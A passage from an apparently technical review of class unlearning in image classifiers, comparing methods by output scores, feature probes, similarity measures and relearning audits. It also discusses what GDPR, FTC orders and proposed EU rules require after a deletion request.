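The sparsity penalty matches retraining exactly on MIA efficacy but is the worst method in the table against U-LiRA. SCRUB has the lowest MIA efficacy and is almost last on the nearest-class score, but only TREW does better against U-LiRA. A paper that reported only one of these attacks could present either method as a success or a failure, depending on the attack.

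Rankings also differ between papers that use the same score. The random-labels method has the lowest retain accuracy in this table, at 84.74%, but it reached 95.57% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who used the same kind of network and the same dataset but probably different settings.

Results for face recognition are similar. In the vision transformer tested by Andreou and colleagues, random labels had the best forget accuracy but the largest output distance for the forgotten people, 0.81. With Bad Teacher, the network still recognised those people in 17.9% of test photographs, yet the distance was only 0.48. For the people who were kept, random labels had the smallest distance of the six methods. The membership attack hardly distinguished between the methods, and Andreou and colleagues say it may be too weak for this dataset.

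The result also depends on which class is removed. Retrained networks classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks but only 74.9% of CIFAR-100 beavers as shrews, so the target for an unlearned network has to be measured for each class. After unlearning with random labels, networks classified 46.1% of handwritten eights as threes and 11.1% of beavers as shrews.

Chance plays a larger part than most experiments allow for. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 networks from 75 random seeds on CIFAR-100, and on a version of it that groups the classes into 20. They removed five classes in turn and repeated each removal ten times per network. The usual practice is to train one network and repeat only the unlearning. With I trained networks and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average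 score is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning seed. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. For UNSIR's forget accuracy, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one network would leave a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten networks would bring it down to 2.5.

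SSD always gives the same result for the same network, so rerunning it on that network adds no information. Its forget accuracy varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so measuring its average to within half a point would take about 7,000 trained networks. UNSIR would take about 740, and random labels, which almost always reach zero, would take only one.

Lanyon and colleagues also found and corrected a fault in SSD's reference code that had biased its measure of how important each weight is. With the uncorrected code and the same settings, forget accuracy had varied by only about a third of a point, so much of SSD's apparent reliability at removing classes may have come from the fault.

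## Must the class also be gone from the model's internal features?

Even a network retrained without a class computes features that partly separate that class from the others. For example, features that help a classifier recognise trucks also carry information about automobiles. It is therefore more reasonable to require that an unlearned network's features reveal no more about the removed class than a retrained network's would than to require that they show no trace of it. Many unlearning methods do not meet even the more reasonable requirement.

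*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves with a short construction that a network can match a retrained network's outputs while its features still reveal the removed class. If the retrained network's head has weight matrix W, and v is a nonzero vector with Wv = 0, then adding v to the features φ(x) of every automobile image changes no logit, because W(φ(x) + v) = Wφ(x). But anyone who can read the features can pick out the automobiles by looking for v. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and at most ten logits, so there are at least 502 linearly independent choices of v.

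### Head distillation

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, designed a method called *head distillation* that should pass the usual tests without removing anything from the features. It freezes the body of the original network and trains only the last layer to match the original network's output with the forget class's logit set to minus infinity. DELETE uses the same target but trains the whole network.

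One study compared six ways to remove a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18: head distillation, fine-tuning, random labels, gradient ascent, the sparsity penalty and SalUn. All six reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero. Head distillation, which leaves the original network's features unchanged, came closest to the retrained network on a membership inference attack and second closest on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between outputs. It took 6.2 seconds, while the other methods took about 30 to 60 times as long.

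To test what the other methods had left behind, Jeon and colleagues replaced every network's head with a new one, trained from random weights on 2% of the training images, about 100 per class. After Bad Teacher, SalUn or random labels, the new head correctly classified more than 82% of the forget class's test images. On the retrained network's features, it correctly classified at most 41%. That is still far above zero, even though the retrained network was trained without the class, so the evidence against the three methods is the gap of at least 41 points rather than the 82% alone.

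### A score based on information

A new head tests only the last layer's features. Jeon and colleagues also propose the *information difference index*, a score that covers the whole body of the network. It uses the mutual information between an image's features Z at some layer and a label Y that is 1 if the image belongs to the forget class and 0 otherwise. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

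Nobody can calculate this exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it. For each layer, it freezes the network up to that point, resets all the later layers to random weights and trains them to tell the two kinds of image apart. For a batch of K images, the estimate is the average over k of

log [ exp(f(z_k) · g(y_k)) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_k) · g(y_j))) ]

f is the retrained later part of the network, which turns the features z_k into a vector, and g holds one learned vector for each of the two labels. The estimate is high when f(z_k) matches the vector for its own label better than the vectors for the labels of the other images in the batch. In effect, it measures how well a network retrained from that layer onwards can identify the forget class.

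The index adds up these estimates I over the layers and places the unlearned network on a scale between the retrained and the original one:

index = (Σ I_unlearned − Σ I_retrained) / (Σ I_original − Σ I_retrained)

If the sums were 1.8 for the original network, 1.4 for the retrained one and 1.7 for the unlearned one, the index would be (1.7 − 1.4)/(1.8 − 1.4) = 0.75. An index of zero means that the unlearned network's features contain as much information about the class as a retrained network's, and a negative index means that they contain less. An index of one means that they contain as much as before unlearning. Head distillation scores exactly one.

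| Method | CIFAR-10, one class, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, five classes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |

Bad Teacher and random labels leave nearly all the information about the class in the model's internal features on both datasets. SCRUB, which pushes the network away from the original model's outputs on the forget set, nearly matches retraining on CIFAR-10 but gets only about halfway to that result on ImageNet. Results for the other methods also vary widely, so a good index on a small dataset may not carry over to a large one.

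### Neural collapse and a mismatched head

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) use *neural collapse* to explain how a network can stop naming a class while its features still separate that class from the others. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly. The features of each class shrink towards the class's average, and the averages spread out evenly, as far from one another as possible. Each class's weight vector in the head comes to point in the same direction as that class's average, and the network then picks the class whose average is nearest.

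The simplest example has three classes in a plane, with their averages 120 degrees apart: automobile at (0, 1), truck at (0.87, −0.5) and frog at (−0.87, −0.5). Each class's weight vector equals its average. An automobile then scores 1 for automobile and −0.5 for each of the other two classes.

If we now reverse the automobile weight vector to (0, −1) and change nothing else, an automobile scores −1 for automobile and −0.5 for truck and frog, so the network no longer classifies it as an automobile. A truck scores 0.5 for automobile and 1 for truck, so the network still classifies it correctly. Forget accuracy is zero and retain accuracy is perfect, even though the features are unchanged.

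Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent combined with training on the retain classes leads to much the same result if the network has fully collapsed and the class averages stay fixed. The best weight vector for the forget class then points directly away from that class's average, while each retain class's vector turns slightly towards that average. In real networks, they measured the distance between the directions of each weight vector and its class average. Unlearning increased this distance considerably for the forget class and hardly changed it for the rest.

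They also restricted existing methods to the head. On CIFAR-10, applying random labels to the head alone gave a forget accuracy of zero and a retain accuracy of 93.39%, compared with zero and 92.93% when the whole network could change. Fine-tuning the head alone also brought forget accuracy to zero, while a short run on the whole network left it at 47.67%. This agrees with the BiasShift result, in which changing one bias was enough. Even when random labels were applied to the whole network to remove "airplane", forget accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few updates, but the features separated airplanes about as well at the end as at the start.

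### What a linear probe recovers

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on frozen features. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on images of all the classes, including the forget class, and measured its accuracy on test images. They trained their ResNet-18 networks from scratch and removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. They also removed groups of three CIFAR-10 classes and single CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives the average share of forget-class images that the networks and the probes labelled correctly:

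| Model | Network's own output, 1 of 10 classes | Probe, 1 of 10 classes | Probe, 3 of 10 classes | Probe, 1 of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retraining | 0% | 77.4% | 67.3% | 85.2% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 77.8% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 73.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
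| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 73.9% | 67.2% |
| Singular-value method | 0% | 61.8% | 83.6% | 67.0% |

(With three classes, the singular-value method failed even at the output, where forget accuracy was still 57.4%.)

The second row shows that a probe reaches 77.4% even on networks that never saw the class, so the 74.8% after SCRUB is no evidence that the network retains anything specific to the class's images. After random labels or SalUn, the probe gains another 15 points. The obvious source is what the network learned from the class in its original training, which these two methods hardly changed.

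A simpler test, with no weights to train, separates the methods more clearly. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. It correctly classified 93.7% of the forget-class images after SalUn and 80.3% after random labels, compared with 47.1% after retraining. In a retrained network, images of the missing class evidently do not form a tight cluster of their own.

Scores below the control are harder to judge. The singular-value method, which removes directions from the weights, scored 15.6 points below retraining, and NegGrad+ scored 10.3 points below. Gao and colleagues regard this as an opportunity, because it suggests that a method could outperform retraining by making the network's features less useful for recognising the class. That is an advantage if the operator wants a network that is hard to teach the class again. But it also makes the network less like a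 retrained one, and features that are unusually bad at telling automobiles from trucks are a sign of alteration, just as an unusually low probability is. Retain accuracy was also lower, at 92.0% after the singular-value method and 92.9% after NegGrad+, compared with 94.7% after retraining.

SCRUB's shortfall of 2.6 points is probably too small to interpret, because the standard deviation across forget classes was 8 points for SCRUB's score and 4.6 for the control's.

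The control also depends on the deletion request. When three classes are removed, the retrained network has only seven left to learn useful features from. Its probe score drops by ten points, and every method in the table then scores above it. When one class of 100 is removed, all the methods score below the retrained network, including random labels.

Oddly, on CIFAR-100 the probe recognised the class better in retrained networks (85.2%) than in the original ones (75.0%). Chance may explain part of this, because the averages cover only five classes with 100 test images each. Another likely reason is that a retrained network has fitted the training images of 99 classes closely, while the features of the missing class are still spread out. A probe trained on these features would assign a large region to the missing class, and some images of other classes would fall inside it. The CIFAR-10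 figures support this explanation. The retrained network labelled 94.7% of retain-class test images correctly by itself, but only 90.5% with the probe. If all the extra errors were images that the probe assigned to the forget class, about a third of its "forget class" answers would be wrong. A probe's forget accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its retain accuracy.

### Ten retrained networks as a yardstick

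A single retrained network is a weak control, because two retrained networks also differ from each other. Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without the airplane class and used the variation among them to judge which differences were meaningful. Training all ten took just under an hour on one A100 graphics card.

They compare features by *centered kernel alignment*. Let X and Y hold the features that two networks compute for the same images, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. The similarity is

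CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products between the features of every pair of images, and YYᵀ does the same for the other network. The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the sum so that identical patterns give a value of 1. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change these dot products, so the measure avoids the problem that makes direct comparisons of weights unreliable.

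The table gives the average similarity to the ten retrained networks and the accuracy of a linear probe on the airplane images. The retrained network in the second row is an eleventh one that Yong and colleagues kept aside as a check:

| Model | Similarity on airplanes | Similarity on retained images | Probe accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retraining | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
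| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |

Amnesiac (Graves et al.), SCRUB and SSD all had zero accuracy on the forgotten class and above 97% on the retained classes, so all three would pass on the usual scores.

The similarity between any two of the ten retrained networks on airplanes was about 0.78 to 0.84. Yong and colleagues resampled the ten networks with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated this range each time, and counted a difference as detected if a network fell outside it in at least 95% of the draws. SCRUB, SSD, Amnesiac, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR failed this test on all six measures of the features they compared. The extra retrained network was within the range on five and inconclusive on one, which is about what a sound test should give. Passing would not have proved much,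 because Yong and colleagues treat the test as able to detect a difference from retraining but not to rule one out.

SCRUB's probe score is within a point of retraining, yet its airplane features resemble those of retrained networks less than the original network's do, at 0.517 against 0.580. Both can be true because the probe tests whether airplanes stand apart from the other classes, while the similarity on airplanes compares airplanes only with one another, for example whether a network places a seaplane closer to a jet on the ground than to a glider. A retrained network places airplanes according to which remaining class they resemble, perhaps ship or bird, and the resulting arrangement is largely the same across retrained networks. SCRUB seems to mix airplanes in with the other classes about as much as retraining does, but to arrange them differently.

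SCRUB also shifted the features of the retained images, which it was supposed to leave alone. Yong and colleagues measured how far and in what direction these images' average features had moved from those in the original network. SCRUB's shift was about 4.6 times as long as retraining's and pointed partly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.28 between them. For the extra retrained network, the cosine was 0.54. These directions are comparable because all the networks started from the same pretrained weights. With separate random starts, the same neuron could represent different things in each network.

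### Why the two probe controls differ

Gao and colleagues found that a probe recovers 77.4% of the missing class from a retrained network, but Yong and colleagues found only 45.1%. Both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and trained the probe on all ten classes. The 32-point gap between these two retrained controls needs explaining, because no unlearning method in Gao and colleagues' table of probe results differed from retraining by more than 16 points on one CIFAR-10 class.

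The choice of class can't explain the difference in scores, because Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes and reported a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. Two other differences should have given Yong and colleagues the higher scores. They started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which ought to make the features more versatile, while Gao and colleagues trained from scratch. They also scored the probe on forget-set images that had been used to train it, while Gao and colleagues scored it on test images.

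The remaining factor is how the probe was trained. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes at a low learning rate of 0.001. That is enough when a class already forms a tight cluster, as the 98.2% for the original network shows. A class that is scattered among others needs a more precise boundary, and training may have stopped long before the probe found it. Jeon and colleagues trained their head on only 2% of the data, and it reached a similar figure of at most 41% on retrained features.

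If this explanation is right, a weak probe measures how easy the class is to find, and a strong one measures whether the features separate it at all. Both percentages depend on the probe as well as the network. The difference from a control tested by the same probe can be compared across studies, and the studies agree that SCRUB is close to the control on CIFAR-10. It was 2.6 points below the control in one study and 0.9 points above it in the other.

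### Relearning audits

A relearning audit tries to restore the class and measures how well that works. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned each network on five airplane images and counted the passes until it recognised 90% of the test airplanes:

| Airplane removed by | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
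| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD shows the clearest signs of having kept traces of the class, since it relearned the class faster than any retrained network and lost less accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB's speed is misleading because its accuracy on the other classes was zero. The network was most likely calling every image an airplane. Amnesiac never relearned the class, although the probe had identified 74.7% of the airplanes from its features. Failure to relearn a class therefore doesn't show that the features are free of it.

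Other audits freeze the body of the network and change only the head. Two of them are attacks described earlier. The prototype attack of Ha and colleagues in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* needs a few real images of the forget class, while the attack in *Source-Free Class Relearning* relabels random feature vectors instead.

The paper ran both audits on the same ResNet-18 networks. These are the average forget accuracies on test images afterwards:

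| Class removed by | Prototype audit, CIFAR-10 | Source-free audit, CIFAR-10 | Source-free audit, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10.5% | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 1.8% | 23.1% | 69.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8% | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| SCRUB | 1.4% | 33.2% | 75.0% |
| Random labels | 41.5% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
| SalUn | 44.4% | 80.9% | 35.7% |
| DELETE | 75.9% | 95.2% | 61.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% |

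The audit uses no images, yet it can train a retrained network to recognise 32.7% of automobiles, a class the network was never trained on. This is probably because the network's predictions for automobiles are uncertain. Their features often lie near the boundaries between the classes it was trained on, and the audit assigns exactly these regions to the forget class. Dehghani and colleagues, who designed the audit, argue that recovery without real images shows that the features still have a structure that supports the class. The retrained network's result shows that this structure need not come from training on the class.

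Their *relearning score* combines two quantities. R_f is the gain in forget accuracy, and R_r is one minus the loss in retain accuracy, both as fractions. The score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a network that classifies every image as an automobile does not get a high score. The more useful figure is ΔRS, the difference between the unlearned network's score and that of a network retrained without the same class.

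On CIFAR-10, the audit raised average forget accuracy from 1.1% to 96.2% after unlearning with Bad Teacher, which trains the network to copy an untrained one on the forget set. Average retain accuracy fell from 92.4% to 88.2%. These changes give R_f = 0.951, R_r = 0.958 and a score of 0.95. Retrained networks score 0.49, so Bad Teacher's excess over retraining is 0.46. SCRUB also scores 0.49, an excess of almost zero. Dehghani and colleagues state that a high score with no excess over retraining is not evidence that anything specific to the forget class remains.

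SCRUB's good result did not hold on CIFAR-100, where the audit recovered 75.0% of the class, compared with 46.7% for the control. SalUn's result changed in the other direction, from far above the control to below it. The source-free audit is also unreliable when several classes are missing, because nothing indicates which random vector should represent which class. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes, the source-free audit recovered nothing, while the prototype audit recovered 39%.

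### Images with small changes

The tests so far look inside the network. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) instead tests its outputs for traces that appear only when an image is changed slightly. An unlearned network and a retrained one may both mislabel a forgotten image. If only the unlearned network recognises slightly altered copies of it, the paper calls this *residual knowledge*. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it under changes of size 0.03, which are hard to see. The paper's proposed remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the network with a penalty for recognising altered copies of forgotten images.

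They also prove that some disagreement between the two networks is unavoidable, even with certified removal. The proof uses the fact that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that covers half the space. So if the two networks disagree on half of all possible inputs, almost any image can be changed slightly into one on which they disagree.

Something "unavoidable" in this sense can still be rare, because the guaranteed probability is at most about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or roughly 1 in 30,000 for a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Disagreement on half of all inputs is also a large assumption, though most points in that space look like noise rather than photographs. Two networks retrained from different seeds will also disagree on some altered images, so the 7% should be compared with the same figure for pairs of retrained networks.

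Testing with altered images can reveal a removed class only if the network still has an output for it. A network with no "automobile" output cannot label an altered image as an automobile, whatever its features contain. If the operator kept that output, the test is an easy way to check whether small changes to an automobile image make the network predict "automobile" again, and it requires no access to the weights.

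### Methods that change the features

The researchers who criticise output tests have also proposed methods that work on the features directly.

Gao and colleagues stop the head from drifting out of alignment with the features. Before each pass through the data, they average the features of each class, subtract the overall average, scale the results to length one and use them as the head's weight vectors. They then freeze this *class-mean head* and train the body with an ordinary unlearning loss. Because training can no longer reverse the automobile vector, it can reduce the loss only by moving the features.

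| Method with a class-mean head | Forget accuracy at the output | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy with an ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| SalUn | 78.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 60.7% | 74.8% |
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 31.2% | 85.3% |

Gao and colleagues write that the new head consistently brings probe accuracy well below that of retraining. In these results for one CIFAR-10 class, that is wrong for random labels and SalUn, which remain above the retrained networks' 77.4%. NegGrad+ did not improve. The new head greatly lowered UNSIR's probe accuracy and left its retain accuracy almost unchanged (91.8% with either head), but the resulting probe accuracy of 31.2% is so far below the control that the network no longer resembles a retrained one.

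With the class-mean head, forget accuracy is also no longer zero. The head always contains the current average of the forget class, so it still recognises any images that cluster around that average. With random labels, the network labelled four in five of the forget-class images correctly. An operator would also have to block the label before using such a network.

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, start from neural collapse too. If w_u is the forget class's weight vector, they multiply every feature vector by

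P = I − w_u w_uᵀ / ‖w_u‖²

This removes the part of the features along w_u. They prove that, in a fully collapsed network, the averages of the remaining classes remain evenly spread after the projection, and that the resulting classifier is optimal for those classes. In the three-class example, the projection removes the vertical direction, which moves truck to (0.87, 0), frog to (−0.87, 0) and automobile to (0, 0).

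The POUR-P version applies this projection after the last feature layer and needs no training. POUR-D uses POUR-P as a teacher and trains the body on the forget set alone, minimising ‖φ_s(x) − Pφ(x)‖², the squared distance between the student's features φ_s(x) and the projected features Pφ(x).

In Yong and colleagues' tests, both versions reduced forget accuracy to almost zero and kept retain accuracy at 98.4% and 96.9%. Their features were more similar to those of retrained networks than any other method's, but the similarity score was only 0.63. The original network scored 0.58 and retraining scored 0.80, so they closed only about a fifth of the gap. A linear probe still recognised 83.4% of the airplanes after POUR-P and 70.2% after POUR-D, compared with 45.1% after retraining. Two of three POUR-D networks relearned the class in 15 or 16 passes, about a third as many as retrained networks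 needed.

The three-class example suggests why. The projection maps every automobile to the origin and no other images there. A new head with a constant score of 0.3 for "automobile" would classify every automobile correctly, because automobiles score zero for both other classes, while trucks and frogs score 0.87 for their own. A retrained network would instead place many automobiles among the trucks.

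Le and colleagues also propose a score for features. It is the harmonic mean of two similarities to a retrained network, one measured on forgotten images and the other on retained images. With the similarities that Yong and colleagues measured, the original network, which has forgotten nothing, would score 0.71, higher than SCRUB at 0.63 and only slightly lower than POUR-P at 0.74.

COLA (collapse and align), a baseline from Jeon and colleagues, matches retraining most closely. Without using the forget set, it first trains the body to pull images of the same retain class closer together. As these clusters tighten, images of the forget class tend to fall into them, much as they do in a retrained network. COLA then trains the whole network on the retain set in the ordinary way. Its information difference index was 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on ImageNet, and a new head trained on its features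 recovered about as little of the forget class as one trained on a retrained network's features. On CIFAR-10, COLA took 4.9 minutes, compared with 155 for retraining. These results come from the team that designed both the method and the index, and the studies by Gao and Yong did not include COLA.

### General visual skill or memory of the data

Defenders of simpler methods can reply that separable features don't show that a network has retained the data. A network that has learned trucks, ships and airplanes has to detect wheels, windows, metal surfaces and straight edges. Automobiles combine these in their own way, so a linear classifier can find them even if the training data never included an automobile. Gao and colleagues accept this and attribute the retrained network's high probe score to the general usefulness of its features, which also lets developers adapt a pretrained network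 to new classes. Making automobiles completely inseparable would damage features the network needs to recognize trucks.

The reply works for any method that stays near the control, such as SCRUB on CIFAR-10, but not for DELETE and Bad Teacher. The source-free audit recovered about 63 points more of the class from their networks than from retrained ones. General skill cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of network have it.

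Even this excess may reflect a general ability to group automobiles rather than memory of particular photographs. The original network learned from 5,000 automobile images to give automobiles similar features, and it does this equally well for automobiles it has never seen. The audits' recovery figures are all for test images, so they measure this general ability. *Source-Free Class Relearning* claims only that the class is recoverable, not that the audit reconstructs or detects the deleted training images. To find memory of the photographs themselves, a tester would have to compare the deleted images with new images of the same class, for example by checking whether the features of the deleted ones lie closer together.

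With a pretrained backbone, the control, like exact retraining, covers only the operator's own data. Gao and colleagues also tested vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of cars. An unlearned transformer could therefore match a retrained one while the features of both still depended a good deal on photographs of cars.

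## Which guarantee a deletion request calls for

Whether traces in the features matter depends on why someone wants the class removed, and a model that satisfies one request may fail another. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* opens with an employee who resigns from a company that uses face recognition for secure access. The security manager wants the system to stop admitting this person, which only requires withdrawing a label. The former employee may want the company to erase their photographs and whatever the model learned from them. The company might also want its cameras to lose the ability to recognise this person at all.

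### Erasing a person's data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to erasure. A company must erase someone's personal data without undue delay if, for example, it processed the data unlawfully, or if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. Exceptions include legal claims and freedom of expression.

The company clearly has to delete the photographs. Article 17 doesn't mention trained models, so the duty to change the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful.

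The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request (National Law Review, *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, 2024). A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each case separately (SCL, *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, 2024). The Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain such data through queries. The assessment has to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

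A face classifier with one output per person is hard to call anonymous, since its purpose is to identify people from their faces. Removing one person's output stops ordinary queries from naming them, but the operator still has the weights, and relearning attacks have recovered removed classes from the features. These attacks restore the ability to recognise the class, but it is less clear that this amounts to extracting personal data.

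Retraining without the person's photographs is the safest answer to an erasure request, because the new weights cannot depend on them unless a pretrained backbone was already trained on them. A tight certified bound also suits the Board's test, which requires an insignificant likelihood rather than zero. An operator who only adjusts the weights has to rely on empirical tests. Blocking the label is the weakest answer, because the operator still has everything the network learned from the photographs.

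### What authorities can order

Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) lists the measures European regulators can take if a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data: fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and deletion of the model itself. Before ordering deletion of the model, an authority must consider whether this is proportionate, including whether the model can be retrained. Its decision could therefore differ between a small face classifier that the operator can retrain in half an hour and a model that took months to train.

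A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that, under the opinion, if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect later use of the model, provided the company can show that this use involves no personal data. An unlearning method could in principle make the model anonymous, but the company would have to prove that it had.

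The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a stricter approach. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo app, Ever, to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of face recognition and kept the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photographs, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of people who had not given express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The FTC had already required Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms in 2019. It later ordered WW International to delete models or algorithms in 2022, over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to do so in 2023, over face recognition in shops.

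The Everalbum order covers any model developed even partly with the customers' pictures, whether or not anyone could extract a face from it. A model that starts from the original weights is still covered, however thoroughly the company adjusts it afterwards. On a plain reading, even certified removal would not comply, while a network trained from scratch on other data would. These orders are settlements with particular companies after alleged wrongdoing, so they do not create a general duty to retrain whenever one customer closes an account.

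In California, people can ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. Since January 2025, the state's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The regulations let a business comply by erasing the information, deidentifying it or combining it with other people's so that it no longer identifies anyone. The right doesn't cover photographs that a business obtained elsewhere, such as from the web. Under a separate law that partly fills this gap, data brokers have had to process deletion requests from a single state-run platform since August 2026.

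The Californian wording seems more favourable to blocking a label than the European test, because a face classifier without an output for a person can no longer name them. Relying on this would be risky, however, because someone with the weights may be able to restore the output, and the definition does not make clear whether the system is still "capable" in that case.

### A pending change to the GDPR

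The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to the EU's digital laws, includes an exception that comes close to accepting output blocking. The Commission made the proposal on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The exception covers especially sensitive data, which under Article 9 includes biometric data used to identify people. Under the proposed text, quoted by the Council of European Dentists (2026), companies that develop or operate AI would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find in their datasets or models.

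If removal takes disproportionate effort, the company could instead stop the model from using the data to produce outputs and prevent its disclosure to third parties, as Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) explains. The Commission's example of such effort, which Pinsent Masons quotes, is having to re-engineer a model to remove sensitive data it has memorised.

The exception would probably not help the operator of a face recognition system. According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, it applies only if the company does not need the sensitive data for its purpose, and the purpose of such a system is to identify faces. It might help a company that trained an image classifier on street photographs and later found identifiable faces in them. The exception would apply to the restrictions in Article 9, but not to a person's right to erasure under Article 17. EDRi (2026),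 a network of digital rights groups, objects that the exception would let sensitive data remain in AI systems.

The change is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council's version keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The question of whether a model contains personal data would therefore remain. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises another part of the Council's text, which would generally presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. People would keep a right to object in specific cases, but companies would not have to ask for consent first.

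### What a regulator would want to see

No regulator appears to have publicly accepted approximate unlearning as compliance with a deletion request, though there may have been few cases to decide. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a July 2025 meeting on language models between researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning and mostly relied on filters that suppress unwanted outputs. They also agreed that approximate unlearning needs probabilistic or empirical verification, because it lacks the guarantee that retraining provides.

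Opinion 28/2024 gives some idea of the evidence European regulators would expect. The Board looks for documentation of how the company built the model and for tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. For a removed class, a regulator would learn little from the usual membership inference attack beyond what forget accuracy already shows. They would learn more if someone with access to the weights ran an attack fitted to each photograph, and ran the same attack on several networks retrained without the person.

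However, an operator who trains those comparison networks already has a model that complies with the request. The comparison therefore saves work only if one set of tests can justify many later removals, and the uneven results on faces do not yet support that.

Less evidence may be enough when a company deletes the whole model. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm in writing that it had deleted its models. A similar statement from a company that had only adjusted its model would be much weaker evidence, because the company may not know what the model still retains.

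### When a class is a person

In a system that chooses among a fixed list of people, such as a staff face classifier or a household voice identifier, all of one person's examples usually carry the same label. Removing the person is then the same task as removing the class, as long as none of their examples are mislabeled as someone else.

Andreou and colleagues' experiment with celebrities' faces fits this case. The random-labels method stopped both networks from recognising the removed people, which could be enough for an operator who only wanted to withdraw a name. It is much less convincing as a response to an erasure request, because it left the vision transformer's outputs for those people further from a retrained network's than any other method tested did.

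Many larger face recognition systems have no separate output for each person. A network turns each face into an embedding, which the system compares with stored embeddings of known people. Deleting someone's stored embedding immediately stops the system from naming them but doesn't change the network. If the operator trained the network on their photographs, those photographs still influence it; otherwise, there is nothing to unlearn. Either way, the network can still compute an embedding of their face, so anyone with a new photograph could enrol them again. The Everalbum order dealt with embeddings and models separately.

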